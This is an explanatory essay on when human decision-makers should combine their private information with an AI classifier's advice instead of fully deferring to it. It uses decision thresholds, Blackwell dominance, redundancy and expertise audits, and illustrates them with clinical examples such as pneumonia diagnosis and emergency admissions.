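# When to combine human information with an AI's advice instead of deferring to the AI

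## Deferring, deciding alone and combining

Doctors, judges and forecasters increasingly have an AI's estimate beside their own when they make a decision, and the AI's is often more accurate. One response is full deference, which means taking the AI's output as final whatever the human has observed. This takes little time or effort, and sometimes it is the best policy. But it ignores private information, meaning anything the human observes about a case and the AI does not. Researchers have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, long before anyone called the formulas AI, and the question of when to combine the two can be stated fairly simply in mathematical terms.

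Take a chest X-ray. CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and puts out a probability for each of fourteen conditions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, set it against 227 professional radiologists, and it came out more accurate than 78% of them. Its AUC, a standard measure on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.85. (Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accurate" here means agreeing with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.)

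Most of those radiologists would have matched the specialists better by copying the classifier. But the classifier uses only the image, while a radiologist usually has the patient's notes as well. A cloudy patch on the X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the notes mention a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia. If there is no cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. The notes are the radiologist's private information because privacy rules make them hard to collect as training data. A later system that used the notes would leave the radiologist with less to add.

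### Four arrangements

A hospital with such a classifier can organise the decision in four ways. It can let the AI decide alone, which is full deference. It can let the radiologist decide alone from the image and the notes, without seeing the AI's score. It can show the radiologist the score and let them decide, in which case a decision against the AI's recommendation is an override. Or it can ask the radiologist for a probability before showing them the AI's, and combine the two with a formula.

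People can see the AI's score and combine it with their own judgment, or a formula can combine the score with their estimate. Both methods use all the available evidence. Agarwal and colleagues use logistic regression, a statistical method that works out how much weight to give each number from past cases with known answers. The method also needs honest reports, and a radiologist who knows that a formula will reduce the weight of their opinion might start to exaggerate it.

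Even a crude formula can work. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its thirty inputs were clinicians' highly interpretive impressions, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and its designer set the weights by judgement. Among patients who went into remission, the scale's predictions were correct for 90% and the psychiatric staff's for 52%. So a formula can predict well from human impressions even when people predict badly from the same sort of material.

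Anyone who combines a formula's prediction with a person's opinion needs a rule for when the two disagree. Grove and Meehl make this point in criticizing people who, as often happens, say they simply use both. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. People hope that combining will produce complementarity, where human and AI together do better than either does alone, but having both available doesn't guarantee this.

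### Probabilities, errors and thresholds

In a made-up clinic, 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia. The state is the unknown fact, here whether a given patient has pneumonia. A signal is anything observed that bears on the state. The clinic's two signals are whether an AI flags the patient's X-ray and whether the notes mention a persistent cough. The AI flags 16 of the 20 patients with pneumonia and 16 of the 80 without. Three quarters of the patients with pneumonia have the cough, as do a quarter of those without, whatever their X-rays look like.

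| Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, cough | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Flagged, no cough | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Not flagged, cough | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| Not flagged, no cough | 1 | 48 | 2% |

The probability of pneumonia before any signal, called the prior probability, is 20%. Of the 32 flagged patients, 16 have pneumonia, so the probability after a flag, the posterior, is 50%. Reading the notes then raises it to 75% if the patient has a cough and lowers it to 25% if not.

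The same calculations are easier in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A flag is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among the rest (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by 4, raising them to 1 to 1. A cough is three times as common, so it multiplies the odds by 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The prior log-odds are −1.39, the flag adds 1.39 and the cough adds 1.10. Researchers like log-odds because they make mistakes easy to express. For example, a doctor who gives the AI half the weight it deserves adds 0.69 instead of 1.39.

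Multiplying like this is correct only because the cough in this clinic is independent of the X-ray given the patient's state. A real radiologist also looks at the image, so the AI's score already reflects part of what they would report, and combining the two this way would count that part twice.

The AI in the clinic is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often patients have pneumonia. For example, half of the patients it puts at 50% have the disease. But a calibrated score can still leave out a lot of information. The 50% group contains two smaller groups, one with a 75% chance of pneumonia and one with a 25% chance, and only someone who has read the notes can tell them apart.

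Whether it helps to tell them apart depends on the decision. Suppose the choice is to treat or not. Treating a patient without pneumonia is a false positive, and failing to treat one who has it is a false negative. Expected loss is the average cost of these errors, with each weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability of pneumonia, treating has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, and not treating has an expected loss of *p* times the cost of a false negative. Treatment is the better choice when *p* is above

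cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 1/2. If a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, it falls to 1/6, and if the unnecessary treatment is five times as bad, it rises to 5/6. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat straight away. The test is worth its risks only between the two. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* still includes a version of this approach. The same logic applies to asking a human for a second look at an AI's verdict, which is also a kind of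 test.

Now suppose an unnecessary treatment in the clinic counts as a loss of 1 and a missed pneumonia as a loss of 2, so the threshold is 1/3. With no signals, the best policy is to treat nobody, which gives a loss of 40 per hundred patients. Using the AI alone reduces the loss to 24, and using the cough alone reduces it to 30. Using both, the clinic treats only flagged patients with a cough, and the loss is 20.

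The value of information is how much a signal reduces expected loss when it is used as well as possible. By that measure, the AI on its own is worth 16 and the cough on its own is worth 10. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) stress that what matters for a team is how much a signal adds to the information already there. The cough adds only 4 to the AI's advice, and full deference wastes that 4.

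At other costs it wastes nothing. Let a missed pneumonia cost 5, so that the threshold drops to 1/6. Every flagged patient now gets treatment, since 25% is well over the line. Patients without a flag go untreated, even the ones with a cough, who at 15.8% sit just under it. The cough is as informative about pneumonia as it ever was, and it changes no decision, so its value is zero. (For a signal to be worthless at every possible threshold is a much stronger condition, which the statistician David Blackwell's ordering of information structures makes precise.)

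Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found the same effect on real chest X-rays. They paired a classifier with each of five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 pairings, and estimated how much the radiologist's reading was worth to the decision at different thresholds. At a threshold of 1/2, the cases where the reading improved the prediction most also tended to be those where it was worth most to the decision, in all 25 pairings. At 5/6, with the same radiologists and images, the estimated value was zero on every case in 18 of the 25. An audit that tested only whether doctors know something the classifier doesn't would not detect this difference.

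### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a leading defender of formulas, in a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In his example, which Grove and Meehl retell, a sociologist's equation gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 0.84. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included one. Each such fact is rare, but there are so many that together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

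Meehl worried that people would treat too many observations like the broken leg, as grounds for overriding the prediction. The example works because two things in it are nearly certain. Anyone can check that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows that a hip cast tends to keep people at home. A parole officer's sense that a prisoner has really changed is harder to check, and it's less clear what it predicts. A probability of 0.84 is odds of a little over 5 to 1, so to bring it below a half, an observation has to be more than five times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A hip cast easily meets that requirement, but looking tired at lunch almost certainly doesn't. Most private information in medicine is probably more like the cough than the cast, in that it deserves some weight but rarely settles the matter alone.

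Grove and Meehl also use arithmetic to argue that overrides are usually wrong. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a hundred yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. Their hit rates on those 80 are identical, and on each of the other 20 exactly one of them is right. If the clinician is right on 12 of the 20, the clinician finishes four ahead overall. Clinicians whose overrides were usually right would therefore beat the formula, but in a review of 136 studies, only 8 favoured the clinician, while 64 favoured the formula and 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the clinician had all the information the formula had and more.

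The arithmetic is correct, but it proves slightly less than that. It implies that overrides roughly broke even in the 64 ties. Hit rates also count both kinds of error equally. When one kind is worse, overriding can be the right policy even if most overrides turn out to be wrong. For example, the clinic with a threshold of 1/6 should treat a patient at 25%, even though treating such patients is a mistake three times out of four.

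Grove and Meehl concede that many disagreements with a formula may involve no special fact, only a clinician weighing the same facts less well and less consistently than the formula does. Those disagreements could outweigh a smaller number of good overrides, and then a ban on broken-leg overrides would make clinicians worse. They advise clinicians to keep overriding but to set a high bar for it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

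### Knowing something extra and using it well

The choice between deferring, deciding alone and combining depends on two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the human knows something that could improve the decision, and the second is whether the human would use that knowledge well if given the chance.

You often can't tell from final accuracy alone whether people's extra information was useless or they used it badly. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl recount, college counsellors and an equation each predicted freshmen's grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. The interviews may have contained nothing useful, or the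 counsellors may have used what they learned badly.

In the clinic example, suppose the threshold is again 1/3 and a cautious doctor who sees both the AI's flag and the notes treats anyone with either sign. This doctor misses only one pneumonia but treats 32 patients who don't have it, for a total loss of 34. That is worse than using the AI alone, or even the cough alone. Amin and colleagues split results like this into two parts. Used perfectly, the AI's flag would reduce the loss from 30 with the cough alone to 20, a gain of 10. The doctor's poor rule adds back 14, which they call a behavioural penalty, so showing this doctor the AI's output does net harm. This could never happen to a perfect reasoner, who can always ignore a signal.

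The value of a signal is thus an upper limit on how much it can improve decisions. Shah and colleagues say the same of their own estimates, since achieving that improvement still requires someone to elicit the human's judgement correctly, give it the right weight and act on the result. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) values signals by what they could add to the decisions that people and AI systems already make, without assuming that those people reason like statisticians. Measuring how close people get to the limit requires observing them make decisions.

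The remedies also differ. If nothing the human knows could change the decision, deferring loses nothing, and training won't change that. With the cautious doctor, deferring improves the result from 34 to 24, but a further reduction of 4 is possible. A formula that combined the flag and the cough would achieve it, and so would a doctor who learned to treat only the patients with both.

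## When the AI's information makes the human's redundant

Even when an AI has better information than a doctor for every purpose, deferring to it can still waste useful information the doctor has. Explaining how requires an exact definition of "better information", which statisticians have had since the early 1950s.

An information structure describes how likely each signal is in each possible state of the world. For a yes-or-no signal about a disease, two numbers are enough: sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the signal flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag. A decision problem is a set of possible actions, with a loss for each action in each state. One information structure dominates another when it is at least as useful in every decision problem, assuming that people use both as well as possible. Two structures are Blackwell-ranked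 when one dominates the other.

### Garbling

Suppose an AI is right about 90% of the patients who have a disease and 90% of those who don't, and a doctor is right about 80% of each group. A clerk copies out the AI's diagnoses but, with probability 1/8, writes down the opposite. The clerk's notes are right in 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of cases in each group, the same as the doctor.

The clerk has garbled the AI's signal. Garbling means replacing a signal at random with another one, using probabilities that depend only on the original signal. They can't depend on whether the patient is ill, which the clerk doesn't know. In symbols, let P(*a* | *s*) be the probability of the AI's signal *a* in state *s*, and let M(*h* | *a*) be the probability that the clerk turns *a* into *h*. The garbled signal then has the probabilities

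P(*h* | *s*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *s*) × M(*h* | *a*).

Rounding a score to the nearest ten per cent or turning it into a yes-or-no verdict is also garbling. An AI's score therefore dominates its verdict, and a hospital that receives only the verdict has lost information before any doctor looks at it.

By Blackwell's theorem, one information structure is at least as good as a second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbled copy of the first. The clerk's trick therefore proves that the 90% AI dominates the 80% doctor, with no need to check individual decision problems.

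Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the definition based on decision problems from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that this definition is equivalent to garbling when there are only two states, but did not know whether this was true in general. Sherman and Stein soon proved the equivalence for signals with finitely many possible values, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

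Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the doctor's signal is a garbled copy of the AI's, anyone with the AI's signal can garble it in the same way and then act as the doctor would have. They would get the same expected loss as the doctor, so their best policy is at least as good as the doctor's.

The other half is harder, because it has to show that a garbling exists using only the fact that the AI never does worse. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) does this with a zero-sum game between two players. Alice chooses a rule for acting on the doctor's signal and sets the loss from each action in each state. Bob chooses a way to garble the AI's signal, then applies Alice's rule to the result. Alice wants Bob's expected loss to be higher than the doctor's, and Bob wants to prevent that. If the AI is at least as good as the doctor in every decision problem, Bob can answer any rule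 with a garbling that keeps his expected loss no higher than the doctor's. Because the game is zero-sum, it follows that a single garbling achieves this against all of Alice's rules. If one of Bob's garbled signals came up more often in some state than it does for the doctor, Alice could assign a loss to only that combination of signal and state, and Bob's expected loss would be higher. So no signal comes up more often in any state, and since the probabilities in each state add up to one, every signal must come up exactly as often as it does for the doctor.

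### Checking for dominance with ROC curves

When there are only two states, such as ill and healthy, you can check for dominance with a graph, because complicated decisions break down into simple ones. A doctor might choose between doing nothing, prescribing tablets and admitting the patient to hospital. As the probability of illness rises, the best choice moves from one action to the next, with a threshold at each change. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, proves that the value of information in any such problem is the sum of its values in yes-or-no choices, each with its own threshold. So an AI that is at least as good as the doctor at every threshold is at least as good in every such problem. This ranking doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

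An ROC curve plots a score's sensitivity against its false positive rate (one minus the specificity) as the cut-off for raising a flag loosens. A yes-or-no signal gives only one point. Straight lines join it to the corners where nobody gets a flag and where everybody does, because you can reach any point on those lines by ignoring the signal at random some of the time. For a given prior and costs, all the points with the same expected loss also lie on a straight line. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses these equal-loss lines to compare classifiers. Lines closer to the top left mean lower losses, and changing the costs changes the lines' slope.

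Once straight lines have filled in any dents in the curves, the AI dominates if its curve lies on or above the human's everywhere, because it then reaches at least as good a line at every slope. If the curves cross, the AI is better at some costs and the human at others. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) warns that we then can't conclude which is more useful in general, even if one curve has a much larger area under it.

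The curves cross in the following example, where half of all patients have a disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, so it misses few cases but raises many false alarms. The human has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98, so they miss half the cases but are nearly always right when they raise an alarm. At a false positive rate of 2%, the human catches 50% of cases and the AI can catch only about 5%. At a rate of 40%, the AI catches 95% and the human 69%.

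Let a false alarm cost 10 and a miss cost 1. Acting on the human's verdicts gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.35 per patient. Acting on the AI's gives 0.5 × 0.40 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1, or about 2.03. It would be better to ignore the AI and treat nobody, which costs 0.50, so 0.50 is the best expected loss with the AI alone. Reversing the costs reverses the ranking:

| Costs | AI alone | Human alone | Both |
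|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 10, miss 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| False alarm 1, miss 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that the AI's errors and the human's are independent given the patient's state. The other columns need no such assumption.

Blackwell also gives a quick test for yes-or-no signals. One signal dominates another if its lower posterior probability is at least as low as the other's and its higher one is at least as high. In this example, the AI's verdict moves the probability of disease from 50% to 8% or 70%, and the human's moves it to 34% or 96%. Neither dominates, because the AI is better at ruling the disease out and the human is better at ruling it in.

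The AI is also slightly more accurate overall, at 77.5% against 74%. An administrator who looked only at accuracy would choose it, and would be right if both errors were equally bad. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point for choices between two options in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*. If the payoff depends only on whether the choice is correct, the information that makes people more confident of being correct, on average, is also more valuable. With other payoffs this may not hold, because someone can choose correctly more often and still lose more.

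### What follows when neither dominates

If the AI doesn't dominate the human, then by definition there is a decision problem in which the human's signal alone allows a lower expected loss than the AI's alone. In that problem, using both signals is better than fully deferring to the AI, because someone with both can ignore the AI's signal and do at least as well as the human alone. This holds regardless of how the two signals are related.

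But "some decision problem" may not be one that anyone faces. In the example above, the human alone does better than the AI alone when a false alarm is between about 1.2 and 25 times as bad as a miss. A hospital screening for a dangerous but easily treated infection would probably never fall in that range. It would still have to check whether the human adds anything to the AI given how it weighs the two errors, which the ranking doesn't determine.

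Unranked pairs are common. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's order as "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one for that reason. The order is especially demanding when there are more than two states. Suppose a cloudy patch on an X-ray is equally likely to be fluid, pus or blood. An AI's alarm goes off in none of the cases with fluid, 50% of those with pus and all of those with blood. A doctor has a weak hunch, which comes up in 40% of the cases with fluid, 50% of those with pus and 60% of those with blood. The AI dominates the doctor, but it would not if the hunch came up in 51% of the cases with pus instead of 50%.

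This happens because the probability of pus remains exactly one third whether or not the AI's alarm goes off. The alarm is therefore useless for any choice that depends only on whether there is pus, such as whether to prescribe antibiotics. After the change, the doctor's hunch raises that probability from 33.3% to 33.8%, which has some value when a choice is finely enough balanced. Blackwell used an abstract signal with the same probabilities as this alarm to show that an arbitrarily small change can destroy a ranking.

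A difference of half a percentage point doesn't justify reorganising a hospital. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) describes Le Cam's deficiency, a statistical measure, as measuring how far dominance fails. In practice, a tiny failure of dominance shows only that deferring gives worse results in some cases, possibly by very little.

### Dominance without redundancy

Even when the AI dominates the human, the human may have information to add. As *Transitional Conditional Independence* explains, Blackwell's order compares two signals that are each described separately. It requires only that some garbling would turn the description of the AI's signal into that of the human's, so the human's signal doesn't have to be an actual garbled copy of the AI's. The 80% doctor's verdicts are as accurate as the clerk's notes would have been, but the doctor may have reached them by talking to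 patients whom the AI knows only from a scan.

Amin and colleagues illustrate the gap with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. An AI and a physician each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their flags are independent given whether the patient has the disease. Because the two are equally accurate, each dominates the other, with a "garbling" that leaves the flag unchanged.

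Out of a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The AI flags 700 of them, along with 9,990 healthy people, so a patient it flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of a patient the physician flags. But both flag 490 of the ill patients and only about 100 healthy ones, so a patient with both flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill. If the AI flags a patient and the physician doesn't, the chance is about 2%.

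Suppose a missed case and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, so treatment makes sense when the probability that a patient has the condition is above 50%. With the AI alone, the best policy is to treat nobody, which misses all 1,000 cases. With both signals, the best policy is to treat the patients whom both the AI and the physician flag, which leaves 510 missed cases and about 100 unnecessary treatments. Total errors fall from 1,000 to about 610, while using either the AI or the physician alone would not reduce them at all.

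Now suppose instead that the physician copies the AI's answer. The physician's sensitivity and specificity are still 70% and 99%, so any comparison of the two records would come out the same as before. But the second flag is now worthless, and a patient with both has the same 6.5% chance as a patient with one. An expert who looks at the same X-ray as the AI is somewhere between these two cases. (Amin and colleagues measure where with overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.)

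Deferring costs nothing in any decision problem only if the human's signal carries no further information about the state once you know the AI's. In symbols, this means that

P(*s* | *a*, *h*) = P(*s* | *a*)

for every state *s* and every pair of signals *a* and *h* that can occur together. The human's signal is then redundant. Börgers defines redundancy through decisions: a person with both signals can achieve exactly what a person with only the better one can, whatever the problem.

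The two definitions agree. If the equation holds, the human's signal never changes any probability, so it can't change the best decision. If the equation fails, there are two patients with the same AI output but different probabilities once the human's signal is included, say 10% and 30%. When the costs put the treatment threshold at 20%, the best policy is to treat only the second patient, but anyone who defers to the AI has to handle both the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

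People could easily confuse this condition with another kind of independence. In Amin and colleagues' example, the physician's flag is independent of the AI's flag once you know the state, so the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, which makes the physician useful. Redundancy requires the physician's flag to be independent of the state once you know the AI's flag. An informative signal can't have both properties unless the AI's flag already reveals the state with certainty.

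A human's signal can be redundant because you could work out exactly what the human saw from the AI's output, because the signal is pure noise, or because it is a noisier version of information the AI already has. To find out whether it is redundant, you need both the human's and the AI's judgements on the same cases, along with the true outcomes. Measuring each one's accuracy separately isn't enough.

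### How the stakes change the value of a second opinion

Redundancy is a strict condition because it must hold in every decision problem. A signal can have no value in one problem without being redundant, like the cough in the pneumonia clinic once the loss from a missed case was 5.

Go back to the 90% AI and the 80% doctor, with half of all patients ill, and suppose their errors are independent given the state. A positive verdict from the AI multiplies the odds of illness by 9 and a negative one divides them by 9. For the doctor, the factor is 4. Since the prior odds are 1 to 1, there are four possible results:

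| AI | Doctor | Odds of illness | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Positive | Negative | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Negative | Positive | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Negative | Negative | 1 to 36 | 3% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Following the AI then gives the best decision in all four rows, so the doctor's opinion makes no difference. Combining the two gives an expected loss of 0.10, the same as deferring. This may be why combining often seems pointless to people who measure success by the share of correct answers.

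If a miss carries a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the hospital should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 20%. When only the doctor thinks a patient is ill, that chance is 31%, so the patient should get treatment. Deferring to the AI gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. If the hospital instead treats everyone with at least one positive verdict, it misses only the 2% of ill patients about whom both are wrong, but it treats 28% of the healthy ones. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.28 × 1 = 0.18. The hospital is right to make this change because it lowers the expected loss, even though it raises the error rate from 10% to 15%.

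The gain from combining doesn't keep rising with the stakes. Here are the lowest expected losses for different costs of a miss, with a false alarm always costing 1:

| Cost of a miss | No signal | Doctor alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
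| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The doctor's opinion reduces the loss only when a miss is between 2.25 and 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the hospital should follow the AI whatever the doctor thinks. Above it, the hospital should treat everyone, because even a patient whom both the AI and the doctor judge healthy is too likely to be ill. The same range applies in reverse when false alarms are worse than misses.

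All these figures assume that the AI's and the doctor's errors are independent. If the clerk replaced the doctor, the loss with both signals at a cost of 4 would be 0.25, the same as deferring. If the AI and the doctor were never wrong about the same patient, the loss would be 0.15, compared with 0.18 for independent errors. The AI is 90% accurate and the human 80% in all three cases, but they disagree 12.5% of the time with the clerk, 26% with the independent doctor and 30% with the doctor whose errors never coincide with the AI's.

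Cheng and Börgers (2024), in *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation*, study this for two experts and two states. They hold each expert's accuracy fixed and vary how their signals are related. Two perfectly correlated experts are worth no more than one. Independent errors are never the best case, because some arrangement with more disagreement always dominates. Disagreement can help because it makes agreement more convincing, or because the way the experts disagree is informative.

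*Private Private Information*, by He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, gives an extreme example. The state is whether two numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1. Someone who sees only one number can guess the state correctly 75% of the time. Someone who sees both always knows it, although neither number carries any information about the other.

In practice, a hospital can't simply choose a doctor whose mistakes are the opposite of the AI's. But these results are a reason not to treat frequent disagreement with an accurate AI as proof that a doctor is no good, since the doctor who agrees with the AI most often in this example contributes nothing.

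### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two goods complements if having one makes the other more valuable, like a lock and its key, and substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) applies the same idea to information. Two signals are complements if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem.

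A second copy of the AI's output is a perfect substitute for the first. For an example of perfect complements, imagine an enzyme that is high in sick children and healthy adults, and low in healthy children and sick adults. Half the patients are children, and children and adults are equally likely to be ill. The enzyme level alone gives no information about whether a patient is ill, and neither does age alone. But if an AI sees the enzyme level and a nurse knows the patient's age, combining their information shows with certainty whether the patient is ill.

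Most pairs of signals are probably neither substitutes nor complements in general, because the answer changes with the decision. Take the 90% AI and the 80% doctor. When both errors are equally bad, the two opinions behave like substitutes. The doctor's is worth 0.30 on its own (it reduces the loss from 0.50 to 0.20) and nothing once the AI's verdict is available. When a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, they behave like complements, because the doctor's opinion is worth nothing on its own but adds 0.07 to the AI's. When a miss is nine times as bad, neither opinion is worth anything alone, but together they are worth 0.27.

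Amin and colleagues describe the same relationship from the AI's side. The AI is worth more to someone who already has the human's information than to someone with no information exactly when

value of both > value of the AI alone + value of the human alone.

They prove that the ratio between what the AI adds to the human's information and what it is worth alone can be any number from zero upwards. The ratio is enormous in the rare disease example and close to zero when an expert looks at the same X-ray as the AI. So a benchmark that tests the AI alone can be a poor guide to how much it will help an expert. A new version could score much higher because it got better at reading what the expert already reads well, in which case the expert gains very little from the upgrade.

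The same applies to tests of the human alone. In the example where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it would be a serious mistake for a hospital to stop asking doctors because their judgement, tested without the AI, didn't reduce losses at all. It would also be a mistake to drop the AI because it failed the same test.

A signal that is redundant given the AI's may become useful when other information arrives. Suppose the hospital's AI sees only a scan that has nothing to do with the patient's age. The nurse's knowledge of the age is then redundant, and deferring to the AI wastes nothing. Once the hospital starts measuring the enzyme, the age becomes essential. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) work out when one signal is more valuable than another whatever the decision and whatever else the person knows. Each possible value of the better signal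 must reveal either the state or the value of the other signal. For an AI to be better than a doctor in this sense, every output would have to either settle the diagnosis for certain or reveal exactly what the doctor had observed. Cheng and Börgers call this condition "significantly more demanding than Blackwell dominance", and it's hard to think of a medical AI that would meet it.

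## Testing past cases for information only the human has

A hospital can use its old cases to find out whether its doctors know anything the AI doesn't. If a doctor's judgement is redundant, then among patients with the same AI output, those the doctor thought were ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the rest. The audit has four steps:

1. Record the AI's output for each case, along with the inputs it used.
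2. Record the human's judgement, made without seeing that output.
3. Record the outcome.
4. Among cases the AI can't tell apart, test whether the human's judgement predicts the outcome.

In the pneumonia clinic, the AI flags 32 patients and can't tell them apart. Suppose a nurse wrote "probably pneumonia" next to the 16 with a cough and "probably not" next to the other 16. The hospital would later find that 12 patients in the first group and only 4 in the second had pneumonia, which would show that the nurse had information the AI lacked.

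The hospital doesn't need to find out what the nurse noticed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also uses people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for their private information. But a decision reflects only the information the person acted on. If a doctor hears a cough and thinks nothing of it, the records will look the same as if the doctor had never heard it.

### Swapping decisions between identical patients

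In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned the fourth step into a statistical test. Suppose a doctor saw two patients who were identical on every input the algorithm uses. The doctor admitted one and sent the other home, and only one turned out to need a hospital. If the doctor knew nothing beyond those inputs, luck determined which patient was admitted, so swapping the two decisions would be as likely to help as to harm. If the doctor knew more, swapping them would usually do harm.

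To run the test, an analyst picks many such pairs and tosses a coin for each, swapping the two decisions if it lands heads. The analyst then counts the errors in the shuffled data and repeats the whole process, say 1,000 times. The share of shuffles that do better than the real decisions, with ties broken at random, is the p-value. If it is very low, luck is a poor explanation for the doctor's record. Formally, the hypothesis under test is

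P(*y* | *x*, *h*) = P(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the outcome, *h* is the human's judgement and *x* is the set of inputs. This is the redundancy equation from the previous section, with the AI's inputs in place of its output.

If the analyst matches patients on the AI's output, a positive result shows that the doctor's opinion could improve this particular AI's output. But the doctor may only be making better use of facts the AI already has, in which case a better AI might make the doctor's opinion redundant. If the analyst matches patients on all the AI's inputs, a positive result shows that the doctor could add something to any algorithm that uses those inputs.

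Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each one. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula for this decision, adds up points from nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of the patients met this definition.

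| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Judging by the table, the hospitals would have done no worse if they had let the formula decide. But the formula leaves out some relevant facts that a doctor can learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

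The test found strong evidence that the doctors used facts like these. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed admission. They admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44. The chance of doing at least that well by tossing coins is less than one in ten billion. The result doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error is, because the wrong choice in such a pair produces both a missed case and an unnecessary admission, while the right choice produces neither.

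The effect is small, though. Coin tosses would have led to about 40 more errors among these 2,000 patients, or 2 per hundred. This is partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone, so few pairs could provide evidence of what they knew. If they had written down a probability for each patient, the records might have shown that they knew more.

### Why separate track records are not enough

Nobody could tell from the doctors' 55% accuracy that they had information the formula lacked. Alur and colleagues show why with a made-up example. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two numbers, *X* and *U*, plus some noise. An algorithm is given only *X* and uses it perfectly. An expert sees both numbers but considers only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert has information about *U* that no algorithm could compute from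 *X*.

A different expert might look only at whether *X* is positive and guess the rest. This expert could have an equally poor record but would have nothing to add. To tell the two experts apart, you have to check whether their predictions still vary with the outcome among cases where *X* is the same.

A doctor can outperform a badly built algorithm while using exactly the same facts, so a good track record doesn't prove that the doctor has extra information. If the doctor has none, the hospital should fix the algorithm before it pays for a second opinion on every patient.

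### Grouping cases that look alike to an algorithm

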